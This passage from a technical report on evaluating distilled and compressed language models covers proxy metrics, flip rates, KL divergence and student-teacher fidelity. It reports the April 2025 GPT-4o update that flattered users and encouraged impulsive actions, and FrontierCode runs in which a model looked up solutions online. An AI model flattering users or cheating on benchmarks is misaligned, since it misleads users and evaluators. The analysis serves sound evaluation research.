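Moderate selection helps because it removes the worst versions, but choosing only from the top ten is worse than ignoring the ratings. A developer who distils many students and keeps the one with the highest score applies this kind of selection pressure. Training on the ratings applies stronger pressure because it can produce new flattering versions.

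On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's usual offline tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and started to withdraw it on 28 April.

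The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people. OpenAI published no figures and described its assessment as preliminary, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

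### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Developers usually measure how well a model writes software by running automated tests on its code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared this measure with the judgement of people who maintain software projects.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into its project. Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests, so only the other four show a gap between passing the tests and being ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing one of these four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed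 1.3 hours to do a whole task.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives much stronger evidence. It concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 submissions by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

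On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the benchmark's, and about half of the submissions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The gap also seemed to widen with newer models, but METR considers this evidence weak because the trend was no longer significant when it included only models that were the best at the time of their release.

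A human developer would normally revise a rejected submission, whereas the models had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

Automated tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others let incomplete solutions pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% pass rate came from broken ones.

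A better proxy can include the maintainers' criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 150 tasks from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and specified which faults would stop them from merging a solution. Any such fault reduces the score for that task to zero. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Another language model judges whether solutions meet some of the criteria, and it may make mistakes. In some runs, a model unfairly looked up a solution on the internet, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this later version of the benchmark gives such runs zero.

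None of the developers in these cases had described their model as a distilled student, but developers judge students with the same kinds of metric. Distillation can also build a metric's faults into the training data. If a developer keeps only the teacher's solutions that pass automated tests, the student still learns from some correct code that maintainers would reject.

### Checking a proxy against past changes

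Online companies have long experience of this problem. They may want to know whether a change to a website will keep customers for six months, but they have to decide within a week or two, so they use early signals such as clicks. To validate such a proxy, a company collects past changes for which it knows both the early signal and the eventual outcome. It then calculates

$$\text{directional accuracy} = \frac{\text{changes in which proxy and outcome moved the same way}}{\text{all past changes}}$$

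and repeats the calculation for each segment, such as new and long-standing customers. A developer of distilled models can treat earlier versions of a student as the past changes.

High directional accuracy can be misleading if most of the past changes were good. Suppose the clinic has updated its model 20 times, and 16 of the updates helped patients while the other four harmed them. A proxy that rose every time has a directional accuracy of 80%, although it detected none of the harmful updates.

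*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) evaluates proxy metrics on 80 A/B tests simulated from two public datasets, 50 from advertising and 30 from video recommendations. The best proxies correctly predicted the direction of the long-term effect in 100% of the advertising tests and 97% of the video tests. But that effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests, which were random portions of one trial, and in 29 of the 30 video tests, so always choosing to launch would have done equally well. The best proxies favoured the only harmful change in the data.

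Amudala also counted how often the proxy's direction within a user segment contradicted the overall long-term effect, which happened in 13% of cases for advertising and 68% for video. Noise may explain part of the video figure, because the data covered only 7,176 users. Even so, a company that looked only at the 97% figure would miss how differently the proxy behaved across groups of users.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop of 26 experts, with 15 online platforms represented. Most participants thought that early and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. At Netflix, a review of 200 A/B tests found that decisions based on two weeks of data would have agreed with decisions based on two months of data in 95% of cases. Amudala reports that the precision of launch decisions in the Netflix work was lower, at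 79%, which means that about one in five of the launches favoured by the early data would not have qualified on the later data.

The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what users see. Facebook once removed some quality rules from its post ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook showed people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. These cases resemble the GPT-4o update because in each, users' early reaction favoured the worse product.

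Sigerson and colleagues also report that a proxy usually works only for changes similar to those used to validate it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, it will raise the 7-day figure without necessarily changing the 60-day one. For the same reason, a proxy that worked for students trained on a teacher's final answers may fail once the developer trains them on the teacher's reasoning.

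Companies use proxies because the real outcome is slow and noisy, but they need that outcome to validate the proxies, a circularity Provenzano (2026) describes in *The Noise Is the Signal*. He studied 69 candidate proxies across 262 past experiments at an online retailer. Only about 10% of the measured variation in the real outcome reflected true effects. A few experiments also dominated the comparison, so for a typical proxy the full set provided about as much information as ten experiments.

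Chance can make a proxy look better than it is. If the group that receives a change happens to have keener customers, both clicks and spending will rise, and the proxy will seem to have predicted the outcome. Provenzano avoided this by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment, making the decision on one half and measuring the result on the other. When he used the same customers for both, the apparent benefit of one standard way to choose proxies rose from 0.249 to 0.562. The clinic could likewise calculate the proxy on one set of messages and the real outcome on another.

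Few developers have anything like 262 earlier students to study. Ten students can expose a bad proxy, but even a perfect record on all ten can't establish that a proxy is good, since one that is right three times in four would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

### What a good proxy can still support

A proxy is most useful when the real outcome is too noisy to guide a decision by itself. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes combining the two:

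$$\text{decision score} = a \times \text{effect on proxy} + (1-a) \times \text{effect on outcome}$$

The weight $a$, which lies between 0 and 1, should be larger when the proxy has tracked the outcome well in the past. It should shrink towards zero as the experiment grows, because a large enough experiment can measure the outcome directly. Chou also concludes that a company should run many small experiments if its proxy is good, and fewer, larger ones if it is poor. Similarly, a developer with a well-validated proxy could use it to screen many students and reserve expert review for the most promising.

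Proxies are also better at revealing large differences between models than small ones. In METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30, and the maintainers also accepted considerably more of the newer model's work. GPT-5 passed on 61 and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet GPT-5's code was substantially worse. A developer choosing between two students with similar scores should therefore have people inspect the students' work.

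A low score can be more trustworthy than a high one. METR's maintainers reviewed submissions that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one. On that benchmark, a developer could safely reject a student that failed most of the tests, but would still need to review the code of one that passed. On SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found many tests that were too strict, the developer would need to check low scores too.

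## Measuring how closely a student matches its teacher

A score, even a well-validated one, measures only one model at a time. To find out how a student differs from its teacher, an evaluator has to run both on the same inputs and compare their outputs one by one.

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which the student and teacher give the same top answer. It needs no labels, so the clinic could calculate it on messages that no nurse has read. For models that write text, evaluators usually compare one token at a time. Once the two models write different words, they are no longer continuing the same text, so the evaluator gives both the same passage and compares their predictions at each position. Researchers call this teacher forcing, although the "teacher" is the given text, not the teacher model.

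### Comparing probabilities

Suppose the clinic's models also draft replies to patients, and that only three next words are possible at each of two positions:

| Text so far | Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please come in" | today | 50% | 40% |
| | tomorrow | 40% | 50% |
| | soon | 10% | 10% |
| "Take one tablet twice a" | day | 90% | 70% |
| | week | 5% | 15% |
| | month | 5% | 15% |

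A token flip is a position where the teacher and student rank different tokens first. For example, if the teacher ranks "today" first and the student ranks "tomorrow" first at one position, and both rank "day" first at the next, only the first position is a token flip.

Total variation measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left|p_j^{\text{teacher}} - p_j^{\text{student}}\right|$$

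The same probabilities also give a KL divergence from teacher to student, using the formula from the classical loss:

| | "Please come in" | "Take one tablet twice a" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token flip | yes | no | 50% |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.069 |

Both distances are larger at the position without a flip. Which position matters more depends on how the clinic generates text. If the model always writes its most likely word, only the first reply changes. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, the student will write "week" or "month" 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the teacher.

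That 20-point gap equals the total variation at the second position. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same group of outputs, so it never exceeds 1. KL grows without bound as the student's probability for a word that the teacher uses approaches zero.

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares quantized models by their total variation distance and notes that grouping outputs can never increase it. If the clinic treats "today" and "tomorrow" as equally prompt, the total variation at the first position falls from 0.10 to zero.

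Agreement and divergence can rank two students differently. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to train two students from the same 8-billion-parameter model, one on the teacher's written answers and the other by on-policy distillation. The student trained on written answers agreed with the teacher's top token slightly more often, at 94.25% against 93.82%. But it was further from the teacher in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to KL that compares each model with the average of the two, at 0.0172 against 0.0147. The original model's divergence was 0.0170 before any distillation, so by this measure training on written answers brought the student no closer to the teacher.

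A likely reason is that written answers show only the word the teacher chose, so the student becomes too sure of it. The comparison is imperfect because Dong and colleagues tested each student on text it wrote itself.

### Drops and gains

An answer flip is a test item that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. It is a drop if the student fails and a gain if the student succeeds. Papers call both token flips and answer flips "flips", but the two measure different things. Replacing "start" with "begin" is a token flip that leaves an answer correct, while adding "not" can make a right answer wrong.

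Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, give an exact relation between answer flips and scores. They call the total number of flips the volume, $V$, and the share of them that are gains the direction, $f$. On a test of $N$ items,

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

Each gain raises the score by one item and each drop lowers it by one, so the net change is gains minus drops, which equals $V(2f-1)$. This formula is exact when every item is either right or wrong and all items count equally.

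Suppose the clinic compares its two models message by message and finds 300 drops and 300 gains:

| | Messages | Drops | Gains | $f$ | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 0.50 | 95% | 95% |
| Urgent | 200 | 65 | 5 | 0.07 | 90% | 60% |
| Other | 9,800 | 235 | 295 | 0.56 | 95.1% | 95.7% |

Over all messages $f$ is one half, so $2f-1$ is zero and accuracy would stay at 95% however large the volume was. Among the urgent messages, nearly all the flips are drops:

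$$0.90 + \frac{70 \times (2 \times \tfrac{5}{70} - 1)}{200} = 0.60$$

On a yes-or-no task like this one, every disagreement is either a drop or a gain. If the messages had no labels, the nurses could learn which model was more accurate, and on which kinds of message, by reading only the 600 where the models disagree. They would not find the 200 messages that both models get wrong.

### How common answer flips are

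Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure of compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), had already proposed a related measure called "loyalty", which is how closely compressed versions of the language model BERT, including distilled ones, match the original's labels and probabilities.

Dutta and colleagues compared quantized copies of the Llama 2 and Yi chat models with the originals on seven tests. Across six quantization methods, accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When the researchers pruned weights or removed the last few layers, flips increased steadily while accuracy barely changed.

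Damaging a model can correct about as many answers as it spoils, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the top margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance was more likely to change a wrong answer. One 4-bit copy changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. A wrong answer that changes also has a better than one in three chance of becoming right, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

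To see whether users would notice the difference, the researchers had GPT-4 grade the models on 80 two-turn conversations. The same 4-bit copy scored 7.0 out of 10, against 7.4 for the original. In one conversation, a user asked for only books published after 1980, and the copy included some from 1954. However, the 4-bit copy of a smaller Llama 2 model scored higher than its original, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, though the change may or may not be harmful in a particular use.

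Even mild compression changes some answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated quantization of the very small model Qwen3-0.6B and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy answered 5.0% of the questions differently from the original, but its accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 49.5%. A 6-bit copy differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions and scored 49.8%. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues leave those changes out, and counting them would have raised their multiple-choice figures by roughly 20% to 40%.

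### Correctness agreement and chance

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure for quantized models, correctness agreement, which is the share of items that both models get right. If two models have the same accuracy $a$, it can range from $2a-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $a$. For the clinic, the limits are 90% and 95%, and the actual figure is 92%.

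The remaining 8% includes the 2% of messages that both models get wrong, so the flip rate is 6%. Rababah and colleagues overlook this distinction when they interpret a correctness agreement of 68.2%, for a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B on science questions, as a flip rate of 31.8%. The original model scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, which implies that 12.6% of answers changed from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, for a flip rate of 15.4%.

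Even that may be too high. On the same test, their original Llama-3.1-8B scored 81%, while all its quantized copies, from 8 bits down to 3, scored about 64%. The score dropped sharply at 8 bits and then barely changed, which suggests the researchers scored the originals differently from the copies. The measure is sound, but these numbers are weak evidence about quantization.

Agreement also needs a comparison with chance, since two accurate models will usually agree even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which Rababah and colleagues also report, makes this correction:

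$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the clinic, the models are both right or both wrong on 94% of messages, so $P_o = 94\%$. If their errors were unrelated, that share would be $P_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$. Kappa is therefore 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The student shares some of its teacher's errors, since both models are wrong on 200 messages and would both be wrong on only about 25 if their errors were unrelated. But it is much less faithful than one would think from the 94% agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes a similar correction using the models' probabilities as well as their top answers.

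### How probability differences become token flips

Developers often publish only an average KL divergence, so a buyer can't directly see how many outputs have changed. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied how KL divergence relates to the number of changed outputs in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning, the removal of whole layers, and random noise added to the weights.

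The share of token flips was close to the average total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If a copy has an average total variation of 0.04, its top token should differ from the original's at about 4% of positions.

Felicio also proves a weaker relation that holds for any two models. The top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the original model's two highest probabilities. After "Please come in" the teacher's gap was 0.10, so a total variation of 0.05 could have flipped the top token. After "Take one tablet twice a" the gap was 0.85, so a flip would have needed at least 0.425. This rule allows many more flips than the 802 copies had. Felicio attributes the ratio near 1 to compression changing a model's logits in a way that resembles random noise.

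For small changes, the number of flips grows with the square root of KL. If compression moves the logits by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and so does the number of flips. KL is at its minimum of zero when nothing changes, so near that point it grows with $\varepsilon^2$. Four times the KL therefore means only about twice as many flips. For example, Google trained some versions of Gemma 3 to tolerate 4-bit weights. These versions had 29% to 57% of the KL of ordinary 4-bit copies, but 55% to 77% of the flips.

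Two texts with the same average KL can also differ in how many flips they have. If every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text one token in 25 has a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none, both texts average 0.01. The average of the square roots is 0.1 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the first should have about five times as many flips. In Felicio's data, the number of flips for a given square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts. It was lowest on mathematics solutions, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

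KL divergence is adequate for comparing compressed copies of one model on one text. When the flip rates of two such copies differed by at least 10%, KL was lower for the copy with more flips in only 0.2% of comparisons. For pairs drawn from different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of comparisons, against 1.3% for total variation, so a buyer comparing figures from two developers should ask for total variation.

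A developer who can run both models should count the token flips directly, which takes no more computation than calculating a divergence. Low-precision arithmetic can complicate the count by producing exact ties between the top two tokens. Felicio found ties at a median of 1.2% of positions and removed them by calculating the final probabilities at higher precision.

The rate of token flips still doesn't show whether the flips do any harm. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma 3 4B that gave the same KL divergence on school mathematics problems and nearly the same rate of token flips. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

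### Whether a closer copy is a better one

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can help developers choose among quantized copies of a model. They collected 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, and scored them on tests that included coding, following instructions, using tools and mathematics. They then calculated the rank correlation between KL and the average score, which would be −1 if a lower KL always went with a higher score:

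| Copies compared | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Near the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Far from the original | −0.80 | −0.94 |

KL divergence correlates well with quality across all copies, but most of that correlation comes from badly damaged copies that few developers would consider using. Among the 17 Qwen copies and 16 Devstral copies nearest to the originals, KL did not reliably rank them by quality. The best-scoring Qwen copy had six times the KL of the closest one. None of the 14 versions of the measurement that the researchers tried, including perplexity and agreement on the top token, did better.

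Among the near-original copies, KL correlated more strongly with the volume of answer flips (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) than with their direction (−0.14 and −0.41). A copy further from the original tends to change more answers, but those changes can be gains as well as drops.

KL was no more useful on individual problems. The researchers paired one Qwen copy with each of five others and looked at the coding problems that only one of the two solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Many different programs can do the same job, so a copy can depart from the original's wording without breaking the code.

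The evidence that there is no correlation at all is weaker than it looks in the table. Nikolić and colleagues separated near copies from far ones at a KL below which the correlation was not statistically significant, so the lack of correlation among near copies is partly a result of the method. As a check, they instead selected copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. The near-original Qwen group has so few copies that the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from −0.53 to 0.54, so a useful correlation is still possible. The scores in that group also differ by only 2.4 points, and the tests may not be precise enough to rank copies that similar.

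The researchers also have a commercial interest in the question. All four are affiliated with ByteShape, which published some of the copies, including the best-scoring Qwen copy and the two with the highest KL in the near-original group.

Their practical advice is modest and well supported for quantized models. A developer can use KL to reject damaged copies, but should choose among the rest by testing them on the intended task.

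### From compressed copies to distilled students

Dutta, Rababah, Felicio, Nikolić and their colleagues all compared models with quantized, pruned or otherwise perturbed copies of themselves. None tested distilled students. A student usually differs more from its teacher than these copies do from their originals, because it has its own weights and often far fewer of them.

Some of the results hold for any two models because they follow from arithmetic or proof. These include the formula for volume and direction, the limits on correctness agreement, and the minimum total variation needed for a token flip. The clinic can use them no matter how its developer trained the student.

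The ratio of 1.05 between token flips and total variation is an empirical observation, so it might not hold for students. Felicio lists distillation as untested and expects the ratio to hold where a change moves the logits roughly like random noise. Training on a teacher's outputs could move the logits in more consistent directions. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* that even 8-bit quantization shifted the text probabilities of eight Llama 2 models in almost the same direction.

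The closest evidence comes from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. Felicio paired large models with smaller ones from the same family in 20 combinations, and total variation predicted the rate of token flips with an average error of 3.6%. The smaller models had their own weights, as students do, but the test covered only school mathematics problems. *DistillSpec* (2023) distils draft models for speculative decoding and uses total variation as a proxy for how often the large model accepts their tokens. For any pair of models that both sample at random, the acceptance rate at each position is exactly one minus the total variation.

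In Felicio's data, the square-root rule held up to a KL of about 0.25 and increasingly underestimated flips above that, while total variation remained a fair guide even for severely damaged copies. It is uncertain where students fall on this range. Kishino and colleagues measured KL in a different unit, bits per byte of text, and found a median of 0.44 between models and their 8-bit copies, and values from 0.15 to 1.7 between models of different sizes from one family. They didn't measure distillation, but the overlap suggests that some students may be no further from their teachers than a quantized copy is from its original.

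The link between high KL and poor quality is probably the least likely to carry over to distillation. Rounding a model's weights heavily mostly adds errors. Distillation trains the student towards good answers, often using the true labels too, so a student can move far from its teacher and improve. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, distilled six teachers into five small networks that identify which particle produced a spray of debris at the Large Hadron Collider. All five students of the weakest teacher had a higher AUC than the teacher, with about a tenth as many parameters. A developer who rejected every student with a high KL could discard a good one.

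A low KL can also be misleading, since a student can match its teacher's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that their students copied even errors unique to their own teacher. They could attribute these errors to distillation because they had also trained each student without a teacher. Any developer needs this control before attributing a match to distillation.

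## Why students differ from their teachers when the scores match

Distillation compares only some of a student's outputs with its teacher's, on only some inputs, and leaves everything else unconstrained. For this reason, Wang rejects the retention assumption and calls distillation a "lossy projection". Different models can match on the outputs compared, just as a ball and a flat disc can cast the same shadow.

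Wang writes everything an evaluator might observe about a model $M$ on an input $x$ as a list, which in a simplified form is

$$\Phi(M,x) = (\phi_1(M,x), \ldots, \phi_k(M,x))$$

For the clinic, the entries might be whether the model flags a message, how confident it is, what reply it drafts and whether it asks the patient for more detail. The projection $P_A$ keeps only the entries that the developer uses for training or scoring. Distillation tries to achieve

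$$P_A\,\Phi(\text{student},x) \approx P_A\,\Phi(\text{teacher},x)$$

for inputs from the distillation data. Two models can satisfy this and still differ in every other entry, and in all of the entries on other kinds of input.

Wang defines the off-metric loss for a capability $c$ as

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_c}\big[\,d_c\big(\phi_c(\text{teacher},x),\ \phi_c(\text{student},x)\big)\big]$$

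The evaluator chooses inputs on which the capability matters ($D_c$), observes both models on each one, scores how far apart the models are ($d_c$) and averages the scores.

Suppose the clinic collects 100 messages that are too vague to classify. The teacher asks for more detail on 80 of them, and the student asks on only 30, all of them among those 80. If $d_c$ is 1 when the models differ and 0 when they match, the off-metric loss is 0.5. Accuracy stays at 95% because the clinic's test contains no such messages. The loss would also be 0.5 if the two models swapped places, so a person has to decide whether a difference is harmful.

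This argument establishes that a student can differ from its teacher. Only experiments can show whether it does, by how much, and why.

### Too little data or failed training

In 2021 Stanton and colleagues ran several such experiments, mostly on image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. They trained the students on the teacher's probabilities alone, so that the true labels couldn't make a student's predictions differ from its teacher's.

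The researchers began with an easy case, a very small network that reads handwritten digits. Given enough training images, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images. They then tried a larger network on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories. The student again had the same design as its teacher, but agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even when trained with many extra synthetic images. The extra images raised agreement but lowered accuracy. With few images, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it does not copy the teacher exactly.

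Next they used an ensemble of five networks as the teacher and tried many ways to vary the training images, such as rotating them, changing their colours or blending pairs. The best method reached about 86% agreement. Simple flips and crops, with a temperature of 4, reached 84.5%.

Even the 86% agreement is not all due to copying, because accurate models agree on many inputs anyway. Stanton and colleagues therefore used the same procedure to train control students from an unrelated teacher. These controls often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

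The researchers considered two main causes. The first is too little data, which allows many different students to match the teacher on the distillation data but differ from it elsewhere. The second is failed optimisation, in which training never finds weights that match the teacher even on the distillation data.

To test the first cause, the researchers trained a teacher on half of the photographs and gave students the same half, the other half or both. Students matched the teacher better on test images when they had learned from photographs the teacher had not trained on, but the best agreement was still only about 85%. They concluded from this result and the small benefit from varied images that a lack of suitable data was not the main obstacle.

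Students also disagreed with their teachers on the images used for distillation. With 50,000 synthetic images added, a student with the same design as its teacher matched it on only 95% of them. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, agreement was 60%. In a simplified test with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training data was 79% after 300 passes (epochs) and 83.3% after 5,000. Another common training algorithm produced lower agreement.

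In the most informative experiment, the student started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones, then trained as before. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled on a poor solution, but at 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. The student could therefore represent its teacher almost perfectly, but training from an ordinary starting point didn't find that solution. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

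They also checked several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | What they changed | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|
| The student is too small | Doubled the student's depth | Rose by at most 2 to 3 points |
| The network design is at fault | Used a different design, VGG | At most 85% |
| The dataset is too small | Used ImageNet | 86% to 88% |
| The problem is specific to images | Classified film reviews as positive or negative | 86% to 91% |

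The last row is less impressive than it looks, because two models as accurate as the single teacher and its student would agree on 68% of the reviews even if their errors were unrelated.

Stanton and colleagues conclude that failed optimisation is a root cause of low fidelity, but their results suggest that the data matter too. When the training images were augmented only with flips and crops, students matched their teachers almost perfectly on those images but still disagreed with them on at least 15% of test images. The combined augmentations gave the worst agreement in training but better agreement on test images than some milder ones. More varied data rule out more students that differ from the teacher, but also make it harder to train one that matches it.

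A developer can tell which problem a student has by measuring its agreement with the teacher on both the distillation data and fresh inputs. If agreement is low on the distillation data, the developer should change the training or start the student closer to the teacher. If agreement is high on the distillation data but low on fresh inputs, the developer should use different data.

The differences are also systematic. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) reports an experiment in which some of the training photographs had wrong labels. The teacher assigned low probability to those labels, and the student assigned even less. The student had exaggerated a tendency of its teacher, which in this case helped it ignore the wrong labels.

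### How much the teacher contributes

A student can also improve for reasons unrelated to its teacher. To separate these from the teacher's influence, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with two controls. One control learned from the labels without a teacher. The other used the distillation loss with a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability. This uniform target contains no knowledge and has the same effect as label smoothing, a standard technique that discourages overconfident predictions.

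The table gives each model's agreement with the teacher, followed by its accuracy. The weight on the teacher term is 0.9 for the distilled students and 0.1 for the uniform target. Each figure is an average over ten models with the same teacher.

| Task | No teacher | Distilled | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.5% / 95.2% | 95.8% / 95.4% | 95.8% / 95.7% |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 84.7% / 60.5% | 84.9% / 60.5% | 81.0% / 60.7% |
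| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered images | 80.4% / 64.0% | 86.4% / 64.2% | 80.5% / 64.6% |
| Spoken words (SpeechCommands) | 85.6% / 87.0% | 88.6% / 88.4% | 87.5% / 89.2% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), smaller student | 73.6% / 68.0% | 76.5% / 70.3% | 74.1% / 68.4% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 75.4% / 57.4% | 81.8% / 58.1% | 75.8% / 57.6% |

In the first four rows, the uniform target gave the most accurate models. A developer who distilled the speech model and saw accuracy rise from 87.0% to 88.4% might credit the teacher, but the uniform target, which contains no knowledge, raised accuracy to 89.2%.

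Real teachers did better in the last two rows. The ImageNet test is the closest to ordinary practice, because its teacher was larger than the student and far more accurate, at 80.9%. The uniform target is also easy to overuse. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.9 cut accuracy on the altered-image version of TinyImageNet to 40%.

In the two TinyImageNet rows, distillation raised agreement more when the teacher's probabilities contained information that the labels didn't. The first teacher got 99.98% of its training images right and was almost certain about them, so its probabilities added little to the labels. Distillation raised agreement by only 0.2 points. The other teacher had trained on altered images and got 84% of them right. Its probabilities contained more information about how that particular teacher classified images, and distillation raised agreement by 6 points.

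This probably also explains why the two groups of researchers got different results from a higher temperature. A temperature of 4 helped Stanton and colleagues' students because their teachers were nearly certain about the training images, and softening the teachers' outputs made the alternatives visible. The Shakespeare teacher got only 72% of its training characters right, so its alternatives were already visible. When Mason-Williams and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 4, a smaller student copied that teacher less closely.

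### Why students seem to copy mistakes most

Mason-Williams and colleagues also analysed the teacher's right and wrong answers separately. Students of the Shakespeare teacher agreed with their teacher more often than the best control did, by up to 10 points when the teacher was wrong but by just over 2 points when it was right. For the TinyImageNet teacher trained on altered images, students' agreement on wrong answers was about 12 points higher than the best control's, again a far larger gap than on right ones.

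They explain this through the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each logit. At temperature 1, the gradient for an incorrect class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k^{\text{student}}} = p_k^{\text{student}} - \alpha\, p_k^{\text{teacher}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher term. Training raises the student's logit for the wrong class whenever $\alpha\,p_k^{\text{teacher}}$ is larger than $p_k^{\text{student}}$. When the teacher is right, the label pulls the student towards the same answer, so a model without a teacher will often learn it too. When the teacher is wrong, only the teacher term pulls the student towards that answer.

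The researchers call this pattern "negative asymmetric transfer" and regard it as a safety concern. However, a student could show the same pattern without favouring mistakes. Suppose a control agrees with the teacher on 95% of the cases the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If distillation removes a fifth of the disagreements in each group, agreement rises by 1 point on the right answers and by 12 points on the wrong ones. Their finding that wider students gain agreement on errors faster than on correct answers could have the same explanation.

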